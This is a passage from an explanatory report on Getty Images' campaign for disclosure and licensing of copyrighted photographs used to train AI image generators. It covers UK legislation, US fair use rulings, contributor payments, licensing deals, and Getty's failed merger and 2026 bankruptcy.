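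When the bill returned to the Lords in May, Kidron concentrated on disclosure and left out the requirement to follow UK copyright law abroad. Peers backed this version by 272 votes to 125 on 12 May. The Commons rejected it two days later by 297 to 168, on the formal ground that it would involve public spending. Peers passed a reworded version by 289 to 118 on 19 May, and the Commons rejected that too. On 4 June, peers voted by 221 to 116 to ask only for a commitment to publish a draft bill on disclosure. The government still refused, and the Lords gave way a week later.

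The narrower versions would have helped rightsholders find out what a developer had used, but would not have given them a claim in the English courts if the developer had copied their work in another country. Getty's lawyers faced this difficulty the same month.

The bill became law on 19 June 2025, while the Getty trial was under way. It did not require AI developers to disclose their training data. Instead, it required the government to publish, within nine months, an economic assessment of the options in its consultation and a report on the use of copyrighted works in AI development. The report had to cover disclosure, licensing and enforcement, and to consider systems developed outside the UK.

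### Getty's part in the debate

In January 2024 Getty's chief executive, Craig Peters, said that Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, had to decide whether to back the creative industries or gamble on AI. In May 2025, shortly before the trial, Peters told CNBC that Getty was spending millions of dollars on one case and that pursuing every infringement in court would be too expensive.

Getty does not seem to have endorsed the Kidron amendments by name. Press reports in December 2024 listed it as a member of the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, an alliance of publishers, music companies and other rightsholders that campaigned for transparency. Membership does not show that Getty agreed with every version of the amendments, and the coalition's statements may go further than Getty would have alone. Getty's own statement after the November ruling was as vague about the details of disclosure as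 its 2025 submission to the White House.

### The reports of 2026

In the consultation, 88% of online survey respondents wanted developers to need a licence in all cases, and only 3% supported the government's preferred option, a copyright exception with an opt-out. The respondents were not a representative sample, and creators had campaigned hard for responses, but the result made the option difficult to defend.

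On 6 March 2026 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee urged the government to rule out such an exception and to put licensing and transparency first. In its own report on 18 March, the government no longer preferred a broad exception with an opt-out, but it did not adopt mandatory licensing instead and proposed no immediate change to copyright law. On disclosure, it favoured working with developers and rightsholders on good practice before deciding whether to legislate.

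## Getting permission and paying creators

Getty also wants commercial developers to be required to get permission before training on creators' work, because disclosure alone would not get photographers paid. Its argument is based on how image generators affect the market for photographs, and US courts have so far accepted only parts of it.

### The argument for permission

Getty's main argument is that image generators need photographs for training and then compete with the people who took them. A customer who would have licensed a picture for an advert can generate one instead. Getty therefore thinks unlicensed commercial training should not count as fair use.

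Getty's chief executive, Peters (2024), wrote in *Respecting fair use rules won't prevent AI from curing cancer* that Getty would never challenge models built to cure disease or address climate change, even commercial ones, because they do not reduce the value of anyone's music or pictures. But he argued that models that generate content fail the first and fourth fair use factors, because their purpose is commercial and they harm the market for the originals. He compared licensed generators to Spotify, which attracted customers despite costing more than the infringing Napster.

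This answers the objection that licensing would delay medical research. It is harder to apply to a single model that a company sells for research, programming and illustration. The developer also copies the works before anyone knows how customers will use the model.

Developers agree that they need copyrighted works, but argue that this is why they should be allowed to train on them without permission. OpenAI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in late 2023 that nobody could train today's leading models without such works, because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression. It said a model trained only on books and drawings old enough to be out of copyright would not meet people's needs. On this view, developers have to use openly available web content because no licensed collection is as large or varied.

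Peters replies that companies spending billions of dollars on staff, chips and electricity can also pay for content. Getty's own generator gives his argument some support. It was trained on licensed images, which is good evidence that a developer can license the pictures. But its text encoder was trained on web data, so it is weaker evidence that a developer can license everything a generator needs.

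Getty Images also told the White House that an exemption would be a "massive financial subsidy" to some of the richest companies in history. It compared the idea to Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, and noted that Amazon, Google and Meta had since increased their share of digital advertising to more than 60%. The comparison doesn't show that Section 230 caused the increase. Calling the exemption a subsidy also assumes that rightsholders would otherwise be legally entitled to charge developers, which Getty needs to prove.

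A duty to license could favour the largest companies. PetaPixel's *All The Photo Companies That Have Struck Licensing Deals With AI Firms* (2024) cites a Reuters report that Shutterstock, Getty's main rival, had made deals with Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple worth $25 million to $50 million each. Few universities or start-ups could pay that, although Bria, a much smaller company, persuaded agencies to license their pictures.

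### The US rulings

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that developers had made fair use of books to train language models, but the judges disagreed about the argument that matters most to Getty.

In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup considered the company's AI training highly transformative. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many writers. But he did not excuse Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a central library.

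In a case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren comparison, because a child who learns to write does not enable other people to produce countless competing works in moments. He thought AI output could flood the market and reduce sales of the originals even if it copied none of them, a theory known as market dilution. In his view, this would often make unlicensed training illegal. Meta won because the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. Chhabria also dismissed the idea that rulings against developers would stop the technology, because he expected developers to find a way to pay.

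His reasoning probably suits stock photographs better than novels. A business that wants a picture of a dog on a beach may not care who took it, but readers often want a book by a particular author. Getty would still have to prove that it had lost sales to image generators.

Both judges rejected a separate argument that developers had denied authors fees for training licences. They considered it circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles her to charge one. This reasoning is awkward for Getty, which sells such licences.

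On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit appeals court issued the most helpful ruling for Getty. It decided that ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it trained a rival search tool on them, The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). ROSS had used an owner's material to compete with that owner, which is what Getty accuses image generators of doing. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so the ruling supports Getty's general point about competition but doesn't decide whether that point applies to Stable Diffusion.

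Getty's US case against Stability is before a federal court in Northern California, the district where Alsup and Chhabria sit. None of these three rulings binds that court. The two sides were still exchanging evidence in the summer, according to *Getty Images files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware* (Schrader, 2026).

### The Copyright Office and the AI Action Plan

The U.S. Copyright Office published its analysis in May 2025, a few weeks before the California rulings. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. It thought fair use was likely to cover research and analysis that don't produce competing works. In its view, a developer goes beyond established fair use when it uses vast numbers of works commercially to make content that competes with them, especially if it obtained the works illegally.

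This is close to Getty's position, but Getty wants a fixed rule for competing models, while the Office would still have courts weigh each case. The Office accepted market dilution as a form of harm, though it acknowledged that doing so was new. Unlike the two judges, it also thought lost licensing fees should count where a market for licences exists or is likely to develop. Its analysis is advisory, so courts can reject it.

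The Office also rejected the comparison between training and human learning, which Getty Images calls an "absolutely false equivalence". A student's wish to learn does not entitle her to copy a library. People also remember works imperfectly, while a developer makes exact copies and its model can produce new material very quickly. The best reply is that copyright has never protected style or technique, and a photographer who studies Getty's website can compete with Getty without owing it anything. That reply works for what a model learns, but less well for the copies its developer makes to train it. Getty's other objection, that AI will use more than a tenth of US energy by 2030, is irrelevant to copyright.

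The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, adopted none of Getty's four requests. It did not mention copyright, so developers did not get the exemption they wanted either. In a speech the same day, President Trump said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for every article or book, but he left the legal question to the courts.

### Opt-in or opt-out

Peters thinks developers should ask permission first, and The Washington Times reports that he objects to making creators take part in an "opt-out regime". The Copyright Office agreed that opt-outs conflict with the basic principle that using a protected work requires consent.

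Opt-outs also have practical weaknesses for photographers. A photographer can tell crawlers to stay off her website, but her clients, newspapers and strangers on social media may publish the same picture elsewhere. If she objects after training, the developer can't easily remove what the model has learned from the picture.

The best argument for an opt-out is that developers could never trace the owners of billions of web pictures. An opt-in rule would exclude the work of many owners who would not mind its use, because nobody could find them. In practice, developers under an opt-in rule would turn to large libraries such as Getty's. A register that could recognise a picture wherever it appeared would address Getty's complaint that opt-out technology is untested, but not its objection to opt-outs in principle.

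Getty has not given its own contributors the kind of choice it wants other companies to offer. Gizmodo reported that when Getty launched its first generator in 2023, contributors could keep their pictures out of the training data only by ending their agreement with the company. Getty may have changed its terms since then. It can fairly say that contributors had agreed to let it license their work, but PetaPixel points out that people who joined such platforms did not expect AI training. Even if the law required an opt-in, an agency could give permission under an existing contract, and the photographer might have no say.

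Contributors raised the same complaint when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined Getty's proposed merger with Shutterstock. In *Contributor responses to the Interim Report* (2026), several objected to AI training without a meaningful way to refuse, and one complained that contributors could not audit how the platforms used their work. Their specific complaints were often about Shutterstock. The respondents chose to write in, mostly to oppose the merger, so their responses do not show how many contributors share the complaint.

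### What contributors receive

Getty Images shares revenue from its generator with contributors once a year. It divides one part of the money equally among the files in the training data and the rest based on how much each contributor earns from ordinary licensing. It does not publish the percentage of revenue that goes to contributors or the split between the two parts.

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose Getty sets aside $1 million and splits it in half. Suppose also that the training data contains 100 million files, and that a contributor owns 1,000 of them, which account for 0.001% of licensing revenue.

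- The first half pays $500,000 ÷ 100 million, or half a cent per file, so she gets $5.
- The second half pays 0.001% of $500,000, which is another $5.

She would receive $10 for the year. For her to receive $1,000, Getty would have to set aside $100 million. Getty Images (2026) reported $127.4 million in creative revenue, which excludes news and sport, for the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, $100 million would be about a fifth of a year's creative revenue.

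The formula is easy to administer because Getty doesn't have to work out which pictures influenced a particular output. It also rewards contributors whose work customers already want. But it ties payment to the success of Getty's generator, so if customers prefer a competitor's, contributors can lose ordinary sales without gaining much from the pool.

Andrea Gagliano of Getty told AIwire (2025) that contributors would receive a percentage of revenue "into eternity" instead of a one-time fee. Getty seems to have published no payout totals. Alex (2024), a stock photographer who blogs about the business, had received nothing by November 2024, more than a year after the launch. A reader later commented that Getty had paid "just pennies". One anonymous comment is poor evidence of typical payments, though the amount is plausible given the example above.

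Other companies also pay creators, and they too are only partly open about it. Alex's blog shows training payments from Shutterstock, Adobe and the video library Pond5, which undercuts one merger inquiry contributor's claim that Shutterstock's suppliers received nothing. Adobe paid a bonus in September 2026, based on the files it had considered for training and how many licences they had generated over the year. It sets the amounts at its own discretion. It also temporarily lowered recipients' minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1, which suggests that some bonuses were very small.

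### Selling pictures to AI companies

Getty also sells training licences. Some of its datasets contain pictures, videos and descriptions for developers of image and video generators. Others are for robotics and for systems that search or interpret images. Getty will commission new material for a customer's exclusive use.

The robotics licences don't fit easily with Peters's argument. A robot that learns to recognise a chair does not compete with photographs of chairs, so by his reasoning its developer might not need a licence. Getty could answer that unlicensed training would destroy its market for robotics data, but that is the argument about lost fees that the California judges rejected.

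Getty's agreements with OpenAI and the AI search company Perplexity are licences to display its pictures. PYMNTS reports that Getty supplies Perplexity with pictures and attribution through a software connection. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to show Getty's pictures in ChatGPT and its AI search results, as Fielding (2026) reported in *OpenAI signs deal to show Getty's images in ChatGPT results*.

The terms of the OpenAI deal are not public, and reports differ on whether it allows training. 24matins' *OpenAI signe avec Getty Images* (2026) called the question unresolved. A month later, Gould (2026), in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, wrote that the deal does not let OpenAI train on Getty's content and that the Perplexity deal is similar. Gould, of the Institute of Art and Law, is probably right, since Getty calls the OpenAI agreement a display partnership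 and sells display and training as separate products, but only the contracts could confirm this.

Reema Selhi of the Design and Artists Copyright Society (DACS), which collects royalties for British visual artists, has criticised display deals, saying they are not copyright licences that benefit rightsholders. A display deal gives Getty new income, and users still have to buy a licence to reproduce a picture. But the deal pays nothing for any earlier training on the same pictures, and Getty has not said how much of the fee reaches contributors.

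### Can licensing support creators?

Licensing can earn a large library substantial sums. Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2024, about 11% of its revenue, according to RightsTech's *The Silent Collapse* (2025). Getty's income from training licences looks much smaller. Its annual reports have counted data licensing under "other revenue", along with smaller businesses such as music and prints. If it still does this, training licences brought in at most $5.2 million in the second quarter of 2026, about 2% of its revenue. Revenue from the whole category had fallen by two thirds in a year.

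Licensing fees per picture are tiny. Freepik, another image library, told Reuters in 2024 that it had licensed most of its 200 million images to two large technology companies for about 3 cents each. At that price, a photographer's 1,000 pictures would bring in $30 per deal. EyeEm, which Freepik owns, promised contributors half, which would be $15. Prices may have changed since, and custom or exclusive work should earn more.

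Ordinary licensing does not pay much either. Emmanuel Lavigne, who sells through ten platforms, told the merger inquiry that his portfolio of about 16,800 files had earned roughly 83,000 Canadian dollars since 2018, or around 10,000 a year. Gould puts the median income of UK visual artists at £12,500 in 2024. Training fees of the size reported so far would add little to such incomes and could not replace them if AI generators took much of the market.

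Gould sees a role for collecting societies such as DACS, which could sell developers blanket licences covering all their members. This would help artists whose work no agency represents. A society might bargain better than a photographer could alone, but blanket licences would not by themselves raise the price per picture.

Low payments weaken the claim that licensing will sustain creative work, but they do not prove that training should be free. A photographer may reasonably want to refuse because the fee is too small to make up for the competition from AI. The right to refuse may be worth more to photographers than the fee, and contracts that let an agency decide for them take away much of that value.

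Getty has a commercial interest in mandatory licensing, because more developers would need to buy from libraries like its own and rival generators would lose the advantage of free training data. Getty Images told the White House it was not asking for protection from competition, yet the rule it proposed would deny fair use to commercial models because they compete. Getty's commercial interest is a good reason to ask it for payout figures, but it doesn't make the argument about market harm wrong. Developers have just as strong an interest in free training, and the Copyright Office, which doesn't sell images, reached a similar view of generators whose output competes with the originals.

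### The failed merger and the bankruptcy

Getty had hoped to grow by merging with Shutterstock in a $3.7 billion deal announced in January 2025. The British regulator would allow the merger only if Shutterstock's editorial business, which supplies news, sport and entertainment pictures, was sold. Getty's board refused that condition, and the company ended the agreement on 7 July 2026. Getty filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 21 October.

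Reuters, as quoted by Slashdot, attributed the merger's collapse to heavy debt and growing competition from AI-generated images. But according to Schrader, Getty told the bankruptcy court that its financial trouble came from the failed merger, debt payments of about $239 million a year, and more than $200 million in judgments and interest won by former holders of warrants (rights to buy its shares at a set price). It called the problems at its cheaper brand iStock and among its advertising agency customers "manageable" and said they would not have caused the bankruptcy on their own.

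Getty's accounts mostly support its explanation. In the second quarter of 2026, creative revenue fell by 2.6%, while editorial revenue rose by 9.2%. Adjusted operating earnings after capital spending were $48.4 million, but interest cost $57.3 million. AI may well have reduced demand for stock pictures, and Getty does not separate its effect from other causes. But a company with much less debt could probably have survived a decline of that size. Getty may find its statement to the court inconvenient in the Stability case, where it would benefit from showing that image generators are seriously damaging its market.

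The Getty family and an investment arm of Koch, the American conglomerate, have promised up to $533 million in new capital and will take Getty Images private, according to the company's *The Getty Family and Koch Equity Development Commit to Equity Investment* (2026). Getty expects to complete the restructuring by the end of the year. It has told contributors that their royalty rates and contracts will stay the same.
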